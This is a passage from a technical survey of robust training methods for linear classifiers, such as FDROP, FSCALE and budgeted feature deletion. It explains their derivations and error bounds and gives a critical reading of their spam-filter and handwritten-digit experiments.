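| MNIST, 12 pairs | 100 per pair | 784 | 0 to 150 | FDROP's error rises more slowly |
| Spambase | 50 | 57 | 0 to 50 | FDROP better, even with nothing deleted |
| Researcher's own mail | 50 | 185 | 0 to 50 | FDROP better up to about 20 deletions |
| Three unfamiliar inboxes | 4,000 | 206,908 | None | Accuracy 86.63% for FDROP, 77.20% for the SVM |

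The result for the unfamiliar inboxes is the most convincing evidence that FDROP is useful, because nobody altered the test emails to suit the method. However, it concerns a change of inbox rather than an attack. A filter that spreads its weight over many words is less affected when some words that were informative in the first inbox are rare in the others. Likewise, Globerson and Roweis suggest that FDROP outperformed the SVM on the intact Spambase emails either because the SVM had overfitted its 50 examples or because the data changed over time.

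None of the real-data experiments included the opponent that FDROP trains against. On MNIST, Globerson and Roweis deleted the test pixels at random. Most of a digit picture is blank background with a value of zero, so many of these deletions changed nothing. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, used a program to select the most damaging pixels for each picture. When all pixels counted equally towards the opponent's budget, an opponent with even a small budget severely reduced the accuracy of every classifier they tried, including FDROP.

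For each digit pair and number of deletions, Globerson and Roweis also chose K and the regularisation constant C using 200 separate examples that had undergone the same deletions as the test examples. They tuned the SVM's constant in the same way, so the comparison was fair to the SVM, but both methods had access to labelled examples of the damage in advance, which someone defending against a new attack would not have.

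According to the chapter, the assumed opponent may be too strong, for instance when no features go missing or when there is plenty of training data. FDROP can then do worse than an SVM. The chapter suggests choosing K on separate validation data, since K = 0 turns FDROP back into an ordinary SVM. This works well for accidental losses that already appear in the validation data. For an attack that has not happened yet, it could switch the defence off, because the validation data would give no reason to choose a larger K.

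Training for random deletion can work better than training for the worst case. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues used all 60,000 MNIST training pictures in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) and found that FDROP improved only modestly on the ordinary hinge loss and did worse than training for the average deletion. In *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015), random deletion during training also beat FDROP once more than 10% of the test features were missing.

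Another weakness of the spam experiments is that FDROP's opponent edits legitimate mail as well as spam. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), the collection's legitimate messages came from people's own work and personal mail, so the word "george" and the area code 650 are signs of a legitimate message. FDROP trains the classifier to withstand the loss of these features from legitimate mail, although a spammer has no way to remove them. Setting K to zero for legitimate messages would fit this threat better and require only a small change to the formula. Also, three of Spambase's 57 features measure the lengths of runs of capital letters, so setting one of them to zero does not correspond to misspelling a word.

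### Deletions that turn one digit into another

One figure in the 2006 paper shows three digits before and after FDROP's opponent deletes the 50 pixels that contribute most to the margin. Globerson and Roweis write that the opponent makes a 5 look as much as possible like a 3, an 8 very much like a 5, and a 9 very much like a 7. They conclude that it finds the pixels that best distinguish the two classes, and that FDROP might therefore be useful for feature selection, which means choosing a small set of informative features. In initial trials, FDROP did about as well as an established method that ranks features by how much information they carry about the class.

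But the figure also casts doubt on the labels. If a person would read the altered 9 as a 7, the deletion has changed the class, and FDROP is training on a picture of a 7 with the label 9. Suppose that the altered picture is identical to a genuine 7 in the training data. Both then get the same score, m, and their hinge losses add up to

max(0, 1 − m) + max(0, 1 + m) ≥ 2

No choice of weights can bring this below 2. A larger C only increases the penalty for failing to meet two requirements that contradict each other.

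A key assumption of Globerson and Roweis is that a classifier should not rely on a small set of features to represent a class. This is reasonable for a long email with many suspicious words. It is less reasonable for telling a 9 from a 7, since the strokes that close the loop of the 9 are most of the difference between them. Setting a feature to zero can also change the true class of a digit but leave a spam email as spam. When a spammer misspells "pills", the filter loses a feature but the recipient can still read the word, whereas a deleted pixel of ink disappears for the human reader too.

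The values of K that worked best on MNIST fit this concern. They rose with the number of deleted pixels, but only from about 10 to about 20 on average, even when 150 were deleted at test time. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 pixels deleted, performance improved only up to K = 25. Globerson and Roweis say the best K is smaller than the number of deleted pixels because a few well-chosen deletions do as much harm as many random ones. Wrong labels at high K would also make small values work better. Globerson and Roweis do not report asking people to read the altered digits, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

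## 2007: training against any change whose worst case can be searched for

The derivation of FDROP's quadratic programme worked only for deleted features, and for MNIST the programme would have had on the order of ten million variables, which Choon Hui Teo and colleagues considered impractical. In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo and Alexander Smola joined Globerson and Roweis to remove both limits. They kept the worst-case objective but moved the opponent's choice out of the optimisation problem and into a separate routine, which searches for the worst change to each example. The training algorithm uses whatever the routine returns, so the designer can train against any set of changes for which the search is fast enough.

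### One loss for all kinds of change

The formulas so far assumed two classes and a single score. Teo and colleagues give every class y its own score f(x, y), and the classifier answers with the highest-scoring class. They also attach a cost Δ(y, y′, s) to answering y′ when the true class is y and the attacker has applied the change s. In the simplest case, the cost is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The designer would like to minimise the worst-case cost,

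C(x, y, f) = sup over s in S of Δ(y, ȳ(s(x)), s)

where ȳ(s(x)) is the classifier's answer on the altered input. "Sup", short for supremum, means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if there is no largest one. This cost jumps from 0 to 1 when an answer changes, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Teo and colleagues therefore minimise a different loss:

ℓ(x, y, f) = sup over all classes y′ and all s in S of Γ(y, y′) [f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y)] + Δ(y, y′, s)

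The term in square brackets measures how far class y′ outscores the true class on the altered input. The nonnegative factor Γ lets the designer weight some confusions more heavily than others. Teo and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments.

Suppose a classifier gives an upright picture of a 4 a score of 3.0 for 4 and 1.5 for 9, and turning the picture ten degrees changes the scores to 2.2 and 1.9. The upright picture has no loss, because the score for 4 is higher by more than 1. The classifier still gets the turned picture right, but the score for 4 is higher by only 0.3, so the loss is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If no other change or class gives a larger loss, the loss for this example is 0.7.

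With two classes, setting f(x, y) = ½ y w·x makes the bracket for the wrong class equal to minus the margin. The true class contributes 0 to the supremum and the wrong class contributes 1 − y w·s(x), so the formula becomes the worst-case hinge loss again.

### Why the loss is convex and limits the damage

Teo and colleagues prove two short lemmas about this loss. The first is that the loss is convex in f for any choice of S, Δ and Γ. For a fixed class y′ and a fixed change s, the expression inside the supremum is linear in the scores, so if a new classifier averages the scores of two others, its value is the average of their two values. Each of those two values is at most the loss of its own classifier, because the loss is the largest value over all pairs of class and change. Every value for the new classifier, including the largest, is therefore at most the average of the two losses. The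 same argument works for unequal mixtures, so the loss is convex.

The proof does not depend on what the changes are, so the set of changes can be finite or infinite and does not need the neat geometric shape that the earlier cone programmes required. But the scores must depend linearly on the weights that training adjusts. This holds for linear classifiers and kernel machines but not for neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their scores.

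The second lemma is that the loss is never smaller than the worst-case cost. Let s\* be the most costly change and y\* the classifier's answer after it. Since y\* is the highest-scoring class, it scores at least as high as the true class, so the bracket is zero or more. The expression for this pair is therefore at least Δ(y, y\*, s\*), the worst-case cost. The loss is the supremum of the expression over all pairs, so it is at least as large.

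With costs of 0 and 1, no change in S can make the classifier err on a training example whose loss is below 1. The average loss is also an upper limit on the share of training examples an attacker could get misclassified. Neither guarantee extends to new inputs.

### Charging less for extreme changes

The cost may depend on the change, so the designer can set a lower one for mistakes on badly degraded inputs. Teo and colleagues mention photographs so over-exposed, or reduced to so few pixels, that they are almost impossible to label. With Γ = 1, the cost is also the lead that the true class must have. Suppose an ordinary rotation has a cost of 1 and heavy over-exposure a cost of 0.2, and the true class leads by 0.5 on the rotated picture and by 0.1 on the over-exposed one. The loss is the shortfall from the required lead, which is 0.5 for the rotated picture and 0.1 for the over-exposed one.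 The search therefore returns the rotated picture, even though the over-exposed one is closer to being misclassified.

A picture with a low cost can still produce a large loss. If the true class trails by 2 on the over-exposed picture, the loss is 2.2, compared with 3 at full cost. Even a cost of zero would not fix a transformation set that turns a 6 into a 9. The loss becomes positive as soon as the classifier scores the upside-down 6 higher as a 9 than as a 6, so training still pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer, 6.

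Very damaging changes can also distort the worst-case objective. Montasser and colleagues consider a setting in which the attacker applies one transformation to all inputs, and give an example with two classifiers and four transformations. Under one of the transformations, neither classifier has an error below one half. The minimax objective may then select a classifier that is wrong half the time under all four, because its worst-case error is no higher than the other's. They propose minimising the worst-case regret instead, where regret is the classifier's error under a transformation minus the lowest error that any available classifier achieves under it. The cost term of Teo and colleagues can serve a similar purpose, but only if the designer knows beforehand which changes no classifier can handle well.

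### Adding the worst cases one at a time

The training objective is the average loss over the m examples plus the usual penalty on large weights:

minimise (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ, f) + (λ/2)‖f‖²

If S is infinite, each example imposes infinitely many constraints, and solving the problem exactly is practically impossible. Teo and colleagues find an approximate solution by column generation, which adds constraints only when the current solution violates them. The algorithm starts with zero weights and an empty list of altered versions for each example. For each example, it then searches for the change and wrong class that give the largest loss. If this loss exceeds the largest loss among the versions already on that example's list by more than a tolerance ε, the algorithm adds the new version to the list and solves the training problem again using only the listed versions. It stops when a full pass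 through the examples adds nothing.

The spam message with the words "cheap", "pills" and "order" shows how this works. The spammer may misspell one word, and λ = 1.

| Round | Worst version found | Its margin before retraining | Weights after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact message (all versions tie) | 0 | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| 2 | "cheap" misspelt | ⅔ | (0, ½, ½) |
| 3 | "pills" misspelt | ½ | (⅓, ⅓, ⅔) |
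| 4 | "order" misspelt | ⅔ | (½, ½, ½) |
| 5 | Any word misspelt | 1 | No change, training ends |

After round 2, the classifier ignores "cheap" because it has so far learned only that this word can disappear. Two more rounds bring it to the minimax solution. All four versions end up on the list in this example, but the list stays short even when there are trillions of possible versions.

Teo and colleagues state that the algorithm reaches a precision of ε in time proportional to 1/ε², and that a closer analysis, whose details they omit, improves this to 1/ε. In *Bundle Methods for Regularized Risk Minimization*, Teo, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2010) proved the faster rate for a family of solvers that includes SVMstruct, the column generation program on which the 2007 algorithm was based. At that rate, ten times the precision takes about ten times as many rounds rather than a hundred times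 as many. They also proved a much faster rate for smooth losses, proportional to log(1/ε), but it does not apply here because the worst-case loss has a kink wherever the worst change switches from one to another.

The chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues describes the bundle solver for FDROP. In each round, the solver finds the worst deletion for every email and uses the results to compute one linear function that never exceeds the total loss. It then minimises the highest of the linear functions collected so far, plus the regularisation term. This small quadratic programme has one constraint per round, however many emails there are. Its solution gives a lower limit on the best possible objective, and the current weights give an upper limit, so the solver can stop when the two are close. In practice it needed a few hundred rounds at most.

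The other algorithm in the 2007 paper avoids quadratic programmes. It adapts Pegasos, a stochastic gradient method for SVMs, which updates the weights after looking at a single example. For two classes and a linear classifier, step t picks an example, finds its worst version s\*(x) and, if the margin of that version is below 1, sets

w ← (1 − 1/t) w + y s\*(x) / (λt)

If the margin is 1 or more, the step only shrinks the weights. The algorithm also shortens the weight vector whenever its length exceeds √(2R₀/λ), where R₀ is the objective at zero weights. This doesn't exclude the best solution, because any longer vector would have a penalty larger than R₀.

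After T steps, the objective is on average within

R²(1 + log T) / (2λT)

of the best value, where R is a limit on the size of the gradient. With λ = 0.01, R = 1 and 100,000 steps, the gap is at most 0.006. The number of changes in S does not appear in the formula, but their size does. If the attacker can multiply features by 8, R can be up to eight times as large, and the limit on the gap rises to 0.4.

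### The search becomes the hard part

These algorithms need a routine that returns the worst change for the current classifier, but they don't need a formal description of S. They call the routine once per email in every round, so 300 rounds on 4,000 emails take 1.2 million searches. The searches within a round are independent and can run on separate machines.

Checking every change on a list is fast enough for 20 image transformations. It is much slower for combinations such as the 78,125 versions of a digit that Simard's seven changes can produce, because the routine has to check them all again in every round. Sorting finds the worst deletion quickly, but only for a linear classifier, where each feature contributes separately to the margin. The 2007 method also accepts kernels, which FDROP's quadratic programme did not. But with a kernel the features interact, so the K features that do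 the most harm when deleted individually may not be the worst K to delete together.

The guarantee also weakens if the search routine misses the worst change. The computed loss is then too low, and an attacker may be able to defeat the classifier on a training example that appears safe. The convexity of the training problem does not prevent this, because the error comes from the search.

*Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues, 2014) gives a guarantee for training when the search for the worst case is only approximate. Its algorithm uses one routine that solves the ordinary training problem for fixed data and another, the "pessimization oracle", that finds nearly the worst data for a fixed solution. In each round, the algorithm searches for the changes that would have most harmed all earlier solutions taken together, with some random noise added,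 and then solves the ordinary problem on the altered data. The final answer is the average of all the solutions. If both routines are accurate to within ε, this answer very probably satisfies every constraint to within 4ε. S can have any shape, but the constraints must be linear in the altered data, as they are for a linear classifier.

The ordinary problem doesn't grow in this scheme, whereas column generation adds constraints as it runs. However, the scheme requires a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². Ben-Tal and colleagues also consider the simpler idea of drawing constraints at random from S, but object that it can require many samples when the data have many dimensions.

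### FSCALE

Teo and colleagues extended feature deletion to feature scaling for spam. In FSCALE, the attacker may multiply up to K features of a message by factors between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Setting l = 0 and u = 1 gives FDROP.

The attacker can lower the margin by scaling down words that count towards the correct answer or scaling up words that count against it. Suppose the limits are l = 0.5 and u = 8, and a spam message has two suspicious words that contribute 2 and 0.5 to the margin and one innocent word that contributes −0.3, for a total of 2.2.

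| Word | Contribution | Worst scaling | New contribution | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious word 1 | 2 | × 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Suspicious word 2 | 0.5 | × 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Innocent word | −0.3 | × 8 | −2.4 | 2.1 |

With K = 1, the attacker multiplies the innocent word by 8 and the margin falls from 2.2 to 0.1. With K = 2, the attacker also halves the first suspicious word, so the margin falls to −0.9 and the message gets through. This attacker gains the most from the word with the smallest contribution. FDROP's attacker would instead delete the suspicious words, lowering the margin to 0.2 with one deletion and −0.3 with two.

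The search sorts the contributions and works inwards from both ends of the list. At each step it compares the damage from scaling up the lowest remaining contribution with the damage from scaling down the highest, and makes the more harmful change. After K steps it has found the worst case. Sorting d features takes on the order of d log d operations, or about 3.7 million for a vocabulary of 206,908 words. Most words do not occur in a given email and contribute zero, so a program that skips them has far fewer numbers to sort.

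FSCALE's attacker can repeat an innocent word that is already in a message but cannot add a new one, because multiplying a word count of zero by 8 still gives zero. Teo and colleagues wanted FSCALE to cover spammers who insert common words as well as those who avoid telltale ones, but it leaves out Lowd and Meek's good-word attack, which adds new words. Like FDROP's attacker, FSCALE's attacker also edits legitimate mail.

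### Tests on digits and on unfamiliar mailboxes

For the digit experiment, Teo and colleagues chose 20 changes: shifts by one pixel in four directions and by two pixels in eight, rotations by 10 degrees either way, and slight scaling and shearing. They trained on 10 to 50 MNIST pictures of each digit and compared three SVMs with the same type of kernel. One used only the original pictures, one used virtual examples for all 20 changes, and one used the invariant loss.

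Both machines that used the invariances were significantly more accurate than the ordinary SVM on the standard test set. Both also had more support vectors than the ordinary SVM, but the machine trained with the invariant loss had roughly half as many as the one trained with virtual examples. It would therefore take about half as long to classify a new picture, since a kernel machine compares each new picture with all its support vectors. The experiment shows that invariances help when training data are scarce, but because the test pictures were unaltered, it does not measure resistance to an attacker who picks the worst of the 20 changes for each picture.

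The spam experiment used emails from a 2006 competition, the same ones later used to test FDROP on three unfamiliar inboxes. Teo and colleagues chose the settings on a separate tuning collection. The second-to-last column gives the AUC, the probability that a random spam message scores higher than a random legitimate one.

| Loss | Accuracy | AUC | Settings chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | 74.75% | 83.63% | None |
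| FDROP | 81.73% | 87.79% | K = 14 |
| FSCALE | 83.71% | 89.14% | K = 10, l = 0.5, u = 8 |

On 7,500 test emails, this amounts to about 1,890 errors for the hinge loss, 1,370 for FDROP and 1,220 for FSCALE. The advantage of either method over the hinge loss is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻³²). With the chosen limits, FSCALE's attacker can change how often the words in a message occur, but cannot add new words or remove any entirely.

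As in the later test of FDROP, no spammer was reacting to the filters, so the results measure how well the filters handle a natural difference between mailboxes, not an attack computed against them. Bickel (2006) explained in *ECML-PKDD Discovery Challenge 2006* that email providers want to spare users from labelling their own mail, so they have to train filters on public sources such as newsgroups and spam traps (addresses set up to attract spam). Bickel and Scheffer (2006) point out in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples* that such mail does not adequately represent most inboxes. Pfahringer, who competed in the challenge, reports in *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector* that an SVM had an error of 0.95% in cross-validation on the labelled tuning messages, but 20.56% on the other tuning mailbox. For naive Bayes, the error rose from about 3% to 51%.

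How the emails were turned into numbers also mattered more than the choice between FDROP and FSCALE. For the later chapter, the same four researchers recorded only whether each word occurred and scaled every message to the same length. With this preparation, FDROP reached 86.63% accuracy, almost five points higher than in the 2007 paper and about three points above FSCALE's result there. The ordinary SVM reached an AUC of 90.02%, also higher than FSCALE's in the 2007 paper. The chapter does not report FSCALE results with the new preparation, so it is unclear how much of its two-point lead over FDROP would have remained.

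### Worst-case training as an answer to covariate shift

The chapter places this work within covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes between training and testing but the probability of each class for a given input stays the same. Other chapters in the book by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues handle such shifts by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the test data, which requires a sample of the test inputs but not their labels. The minimax approach needs no test data, but the designer must specify which transformations could turn the training inputs into the test inputs.

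An attack on a spam filter fits the definition of covariate shift only loosely. Suppose that in the training data, messages containing "order" but neither "cheap" nor "pills" are mostly legitimate. Once spammers misspell "cheap" and "pills", most messages with those same features may be spam. The misspellings don't change the true class of any message, but they do change the probability of spam given the features. The minimax objective can still handle this case because it keeps the original label on every altered message.

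The chapter also compares FDROP with feature selection, which looks for the K features that classify best on their own. Feature selection is much harder, although the two problems look like opposites. FDROP minimises a maximum of convex functions, which is convex by the same reasoning as in the first lemma, whereas feature selection minimises a minimum of convex functions, which generally is not convex and can have many local minima. The objective is still generally non-convex if each example may have its own best K features, even though finding those features for fixed weights only takes sorting.

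### Later work on general invariances

Ma, Ganapathiraman and colleagues (2020), in *Convex Representation Learning for Generalized Invariance in Semi-Inner-Product Space*, returned to convex methods because most ways of penalising a violated invariance lead to non-convex problems. When a model trained that way performs poorly, it is hard to tell whether the model is unsuitable or the solver failed to find the best solution. Ma and colleagues measure how much a classifier's output changes under transformations such as a small rotation, and penalise the largest change. Unlike the loss of Teo and colleagues, this penalty does not depend on whether the classifier's answers are correct.

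Training the classifier directly with this penalty can still be non-convex, so Ma and colleagues first compute new features for each input, which is a convex problem, and then train a linear classifier on them. They tested the method on two pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test pictures for each pair and penalties for rotation, scaling and two shifts. On 4 against 9, accuracy was 97.1% for an ordinary SVM and 97.8% for the new method. An older method that adds up the squared changes instead of taking the largest reached 98.0%. They intended the experiment only as a sanity check, and the test pictures were again unaltered.

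Their framework also covers relations in which the label should change with the input. One example is mixup, a training technique that blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportions, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other. With 500 MNIST training pictures and 500 blended pairs, the convex method was 91.4% accurate, against 90.2% for standard mixup. With 2,000 pairs, the gap narrowed to 0.7 points.

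Researchers have since applied the constrained view of invariance to models for which the first lemma does not hold. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) treats robustness as a problem with infinitely many constraints, as Teo and colleagues did. Its algorithm optimises the distribution from which training draws the changes, and the results suggest larger gains than from adding random noise with a fixed distribution. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) minimises the ordinary loss on the original data while keeping the average loss on transformed copies below a set limit. If the classifier with the lowest ordinary loss already meets the limit, the constraint changes nothing, so imposing an invariance that the classifier already has does not reduce its accuracy.

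## 2008 to 2010: features of unequal importance, error bounds and a cheaper learner

FDROP and FSCALE assume a limit on how many features an attacker may change, and they treat all features alike. A blank pixel in the corner of a picture counts as much toward the limit as a pixel in the middle of a stroke. Both methods also lacked a guarantee about errors on new inputs. Ofer Dekel and Ohad Shamir addressed both problems in a 2008 conference paper, which proposed one algorithm based on linear programming and another, based on the perceptron, that needs less computation.

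Lin Xiao joined them for a longer version, which went online in 2009 and appeared in a 2010 special issue of *Machine Learning* on adversarial environments. The issue also included the taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues, a study of engines that rewrite malicious code to escape detection, and work on finding web pages that manipulate search rankings.

### A budget for deletions

Each feature j has a value vⱼ ≥ 0. The attacker may delete any set of features whose values add up to at most N, and may choose a different set for each example. With N = 10, the attacker could delete one feature of value 10 or ten features of value 1. If every value is 1, the attacker is the same as FDROP's, with N in place of K. The value can represent how informative a feature is or what it costs to obtain, such as the price of a medical test.

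Let V(J) be the total value of a set J of surviving features, and let P be the total value of all features minus N, which is the least that can survive. The first algorithm minimises the average of the training errors ξᵢ, subject to

yᵢ(b + Σ wⱼxᵢⱼ, summed over j in J) ≥ V(J)/P − ξᵢ for every permitted J

with ξᵢ ≥ 0 and every weight between −C and C. The required margin is 1 when the attacker spends the whole budget and higher when more features survive. If a permitted deletion makes the classifier err on example i, then ξᵢ is at least 1, so the average loss again limits the share of training examples that the attacker can get misclassified.

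In the earlier example with x = (3, 1, 1, 1), suppose all four values are 1, N = 1 and b = 0. The required margin is 4/3 with all features present and 1 after any one deletion, and FDROP's weights (1/9, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) give exactly these margins. The smallest cap that allows zero error is C = 1/3. With this cap, the first weight can be anything from 1/9 to 1/3, because shrinking a weight already within the cap does not improve the new objective.

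### Replacing the exponential list of constraints

This is a linear programme with one constraint for every combination of example and permitted deletion, usually far too many to list.

Dekel and colleagues reduced the number in much the same way as Globerson and Roweis had. For fixed weights, finding the constraint that an example violates most is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items of different worth and weight under a limit. They allowed the attacker to delete features partially, which turns this search into a linear programme, and used duality to merge it with the designer's problem:

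minimise (1/m) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to Pλᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ + yᵢb ≥ −ξᵢ and yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ − vⱼ/P ≥ λᵢvⱼ − αᵢⱼ

where αᵢⱼ, λᵢ and ξᵢ are nonnegative and every weight is again between −C and C. For m examples and d features, the numbers of variables and constraints are now both on the order of md.

The replacement is exact if every value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number. Otherwise, partial deletion can help the attacker. For example, if two features each have value 2 and N = 3, a real attacker can delete only one of them, while the attacker in the relaxed problem can also delete half of the other. There is always a worst case with at most one partly deleted feature, and a single feature contributes at most C to the margin if no input value exceeds 1 in size. The optimal average loss in the replacement is therefore at most C higher than in the original problem.

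The error is on the safe side, since any solution of the smaller programme also satisfies all the original constraints. However, a classifier with all-zero weights has a loss of only V/P, where V is the total value of all features, so the guarantee is informative only when C is well below V/P.

### Why the largest weight matters

An ordinary SVM penalises the sum of the squared weights, so a single weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.1 receive the same penalty. If no input value exceeds 1, an attacker can lower the first classifier's margin by 1 by deleting one feature, but would have to delete at least ten to do the same to the second. A cap of 0.1 on each weight rules out the first classifier. In general, with a cap of C, deleting k features can lower the margin by at most kC.

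Another common penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, favours sparse classifiers, in which most weights are zero. If ten words carry the same information, a sparse filter may use only one of them, and the spammer then needs to misspell only that word. Dekel and colleagues instead wanted a dense classifier, which spreads its weight over as many useful features as possible.

But sparse classifiers need less memory and computing time. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) measured the trade-off between sparsity and security on spam filters with 200 word features. As the attacker changed more words, the SVM with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly. Combining that penalty with one that favours sparsity gave reasonable security with many more zero weights.

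### A bound on errors under attack

The 2010 paper includes a bound for new examples that come from the same source as the training data and that the attacker then alters within the budget. Let L be the share of training examples on which some permitted deletion brings the margin below κV(J)/P, for a chosen κ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new examples that the attacker can get misclassified is at most

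L + √(2Lβ/(m − 1)) + 2β/(m − 1)

where β = ln(m/δ) + Σⱼ ln max(4PC/(κvⱼ), 1)

For simplicity, the proof assumes that b = 0, that the features lie between −1 and 1, and that all values are positive. If each weight moves by at most κvⱼ/(2P), the margin for any surviving set J falls by at most κV(J)/(2P). Every classifier in a box around the trained one therefore resists the attack nearly as well. The sum in β measures how small this box is compared with the cube of all classifiers that the weight cap permits, whose weights lie between −C and C.

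With 57 features of value 1, N = 7, C = 0.1, κ = 1 and 4,000 training examples, the bound at 95% confidence is about 29% if L is 10%. Because β contains one term for each feature, the number of examples must grow roughly in proportion to the number of features to keep the same accuracy.

### Features replaced by noise

A broken sensor may return random values instead of zeros. Dekel and colleagues extended the analysis to an attacker who chooses which N features to corrupt but not what replaces them. The replacements are random, lie between −1 and 1 and average zero. With all feature values equal to 1 and

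γ ≥ C√(2N ln(1/ε))

the probability of an error under corruption is at most ε plus the probability that some deletion brings the margin below γV(J)/P. (The 2008 version gives half this value for γ, but the inequality used in the proof requires the larger one.)

The square root appears because random values partly cancel out. With 50 corrupted features and ε = 1%, γ is about 21C, whereas an attacker who chose the 50 values could lower the margin by 50C. If the features are redundant, the margin from the intact ones grows in proportion to their number, so with enough features it exceeds the noise even when a large share is corrupted.

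Defending against an attacker who can also choose the replacement values requires a different method. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) describes one that divides the features among several classifiers and takes a majority vote. With 900 features split among nine classifiers, four corrupted features can spoil at most four votes. In a test on recognising italic letters with 25 classifiers, the error was about 6% without corruption and at most 10% with any five features corrupted. The method works with any learning algorithm, but each classifier uses only a fraction of the features.

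Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, study a linear classifier that discards the k largest and k smallest contributions and adds up the rest. If the contributions are 2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.3, and an attacker changes the first to −100, the ordinary sum falls to −99.1. With k = 1, the classifier discards −100 and 0.5, and the score stays positive at 0.4. Delgosha and colleagues prove that, with enough training examples, worst-case training comes close to the best classifier of this type for any data distribution. Their proof assumes that training always finds the worst attack.

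### A perceptron with clipped weights

The second algorithm in the 2008 paper avoids the large linear programme. It adapts the perceptron, a method from 1958 that goes through the examples one at a time and corrects the weights after a mistake. For each example, the new version finds the permitted deletion that causes the largest loss, using the same required margin V(J)/P as before. If the loss is positive, it updates the weights of the surviving features:

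wⱼ ← clip(wⱼ + τyxⱼ), with τ = C√((d + 1)/(2m))

Clipping sets any result above C to C and any result below −C to −C, which keeps the weights inside a cube. The constant b changes by τy and has the same limits. The weights of the deleted features do not change, so a feature the attacker keeps deleting gains no further weight.

The proof tracks the distance between the current weights and those of any fixed classifier in the cube. An update reduces this distance when the fixed classifier has a much lower loss on the example, and clipping never increases it because the fixed classifier is also in the cube. If the absolute feature values of each example add up to at most 1, the average loss over one pass exceeds that of the best fixed classifier by at most C√(2(d + 1)/m).

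This result concerns a sequence of changing classifiers, while the designer needs a single one. The algorithm therefore returns the average of all the weight vectors from the pass. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected worst-case loss of this average exceeds the lowest that any classifier in the cube can achieve by at most

(3C + V/P) √(2(d + 1 + ln(2/δ))/m)

Quadrupling the number of examples halves this gap. But with 57 features of value 1, N = 7, C = 1 and 4,000 examples, the gap is still about 0.73 at 95% confidence, which is too large for the formula to give a useful guarantee of accuracy.

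### Experiments

The simplest test used 1,000 artificial examples, each with 20 ordinary features and a label that was flipped with a probability of 20%. Two extra features were exact copies of the resulting label. Dekel and colleagues gave each copy a value of 10 and each ordinary feature a value of 1. The SVM and the linear programme still made no errors when one copy was removed from the test data. When both were removed, the SVM's error was 0.477, close to guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on the copies. The linear programme with N = 20 had an error of 0.22, close to the best possible. Its budget of 20 was exactly the combined value of the two copies, so it had been trained for the same amount of removal as in the test.

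The 2008 paper also repeated the random-deletion tests of Globerson and Roweis with 50 training examples, on Spambase and on the digits 4 and 7. The linear programme clearly outperformed both FDROP and the SVM.

The main experiments in the 2010 paper used an attacker who chose the deletions for each test example. The comparison method was FDROP, trained with the stochastic solver of Teo and colleagues. For the two collections of digits, the results are averaged over all 45 pairs of digits.

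| Data | Examples | Features | Features deleted | Features replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, benign or malignant | 569 | 10 | Same as FDROP, better than the SVM | No clear difference between any methods |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 57 | Same as FDROP, better than the SVM | Same as FDROP, better than the SVM |
| USPS digits | 9,298 | 256 | Better than both | Better than both |
| MNIST digits | 70,000 | 784 | Better than both | Better than both |

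The linear programme seemed more accurate against deletion, and the perceptron did better against noise.

The simulated attacker was greedy: it ranked the features by the damage that deleting each would do per unit of value, then went down the list, deleting each feature that still fitted the budget. This can miss the worst case when the values differ. Suppose the budget N is 3, one feature of value 2 contributes 2.2 to the margin, and another of value 3 contributes 3. The greedy attacker deletes the first and has too little budget left to delete the second, although deleting only the second would do more harm. The measured errors may therefore be lower than those a perfect attacker would cause.

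### What the feature values assume

For the real data, Dekel and colleagues calculated the values from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For each feature, they looked for the threshold c at which knowing whether the feature exceeds c reveals most about the class:

vⱼ = (1/Z) max over c of I(xⱼ > c; y)

The constant Z scales the values so that they average 1. A corner pixel that is always blank has a value of zero, so deleting it uses none of the attacker's budget but also achieves nothing. If a pixel in the middle has a value of 5, an attacker with a budget of 50 can delete only ten such pixels.

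On Spambase, most values came out nearly equal, so the heuristic changed little. On MNIST it was essential, because with equal values even a small N severely degraded every classifier. The good results on MNIST therefore depend on the assumption that informative pixels are harder to corrupt. Dekel and colleagues defend this assumption by suggesting that an engineer could put more reliable sensors where the important pixels are. This makes sense for a camera, but there is no similar reason why a telltale word should be harder for a spammer to misspell.

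The feature values also complicate the comparison with FDROP, which trains against an attacker for whom every feature counts equally. On the digits, the test attacker was limited by the unequal values, and only the new algorithms had used them in training. Dekel and colleagues attribute the new algorithms' lead to the redundancy of the pixels, which a dense classifier can exploit. But in an artificial test with 40 features, any three of which could separate the classes before noise was added, the linear programme and FDROP performed similarly under deletion. Training with the same values as the attacker may explain part of the lead on the digits.

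Making changes to informative pixels count more towards the attacker's limit may also help keep the labels correct, since it makes a 9 harder to turn into a 7. But a single fixed value per pixel is a crude safeguard, because the pixels that matter differ from one handwritten 9 to the next.

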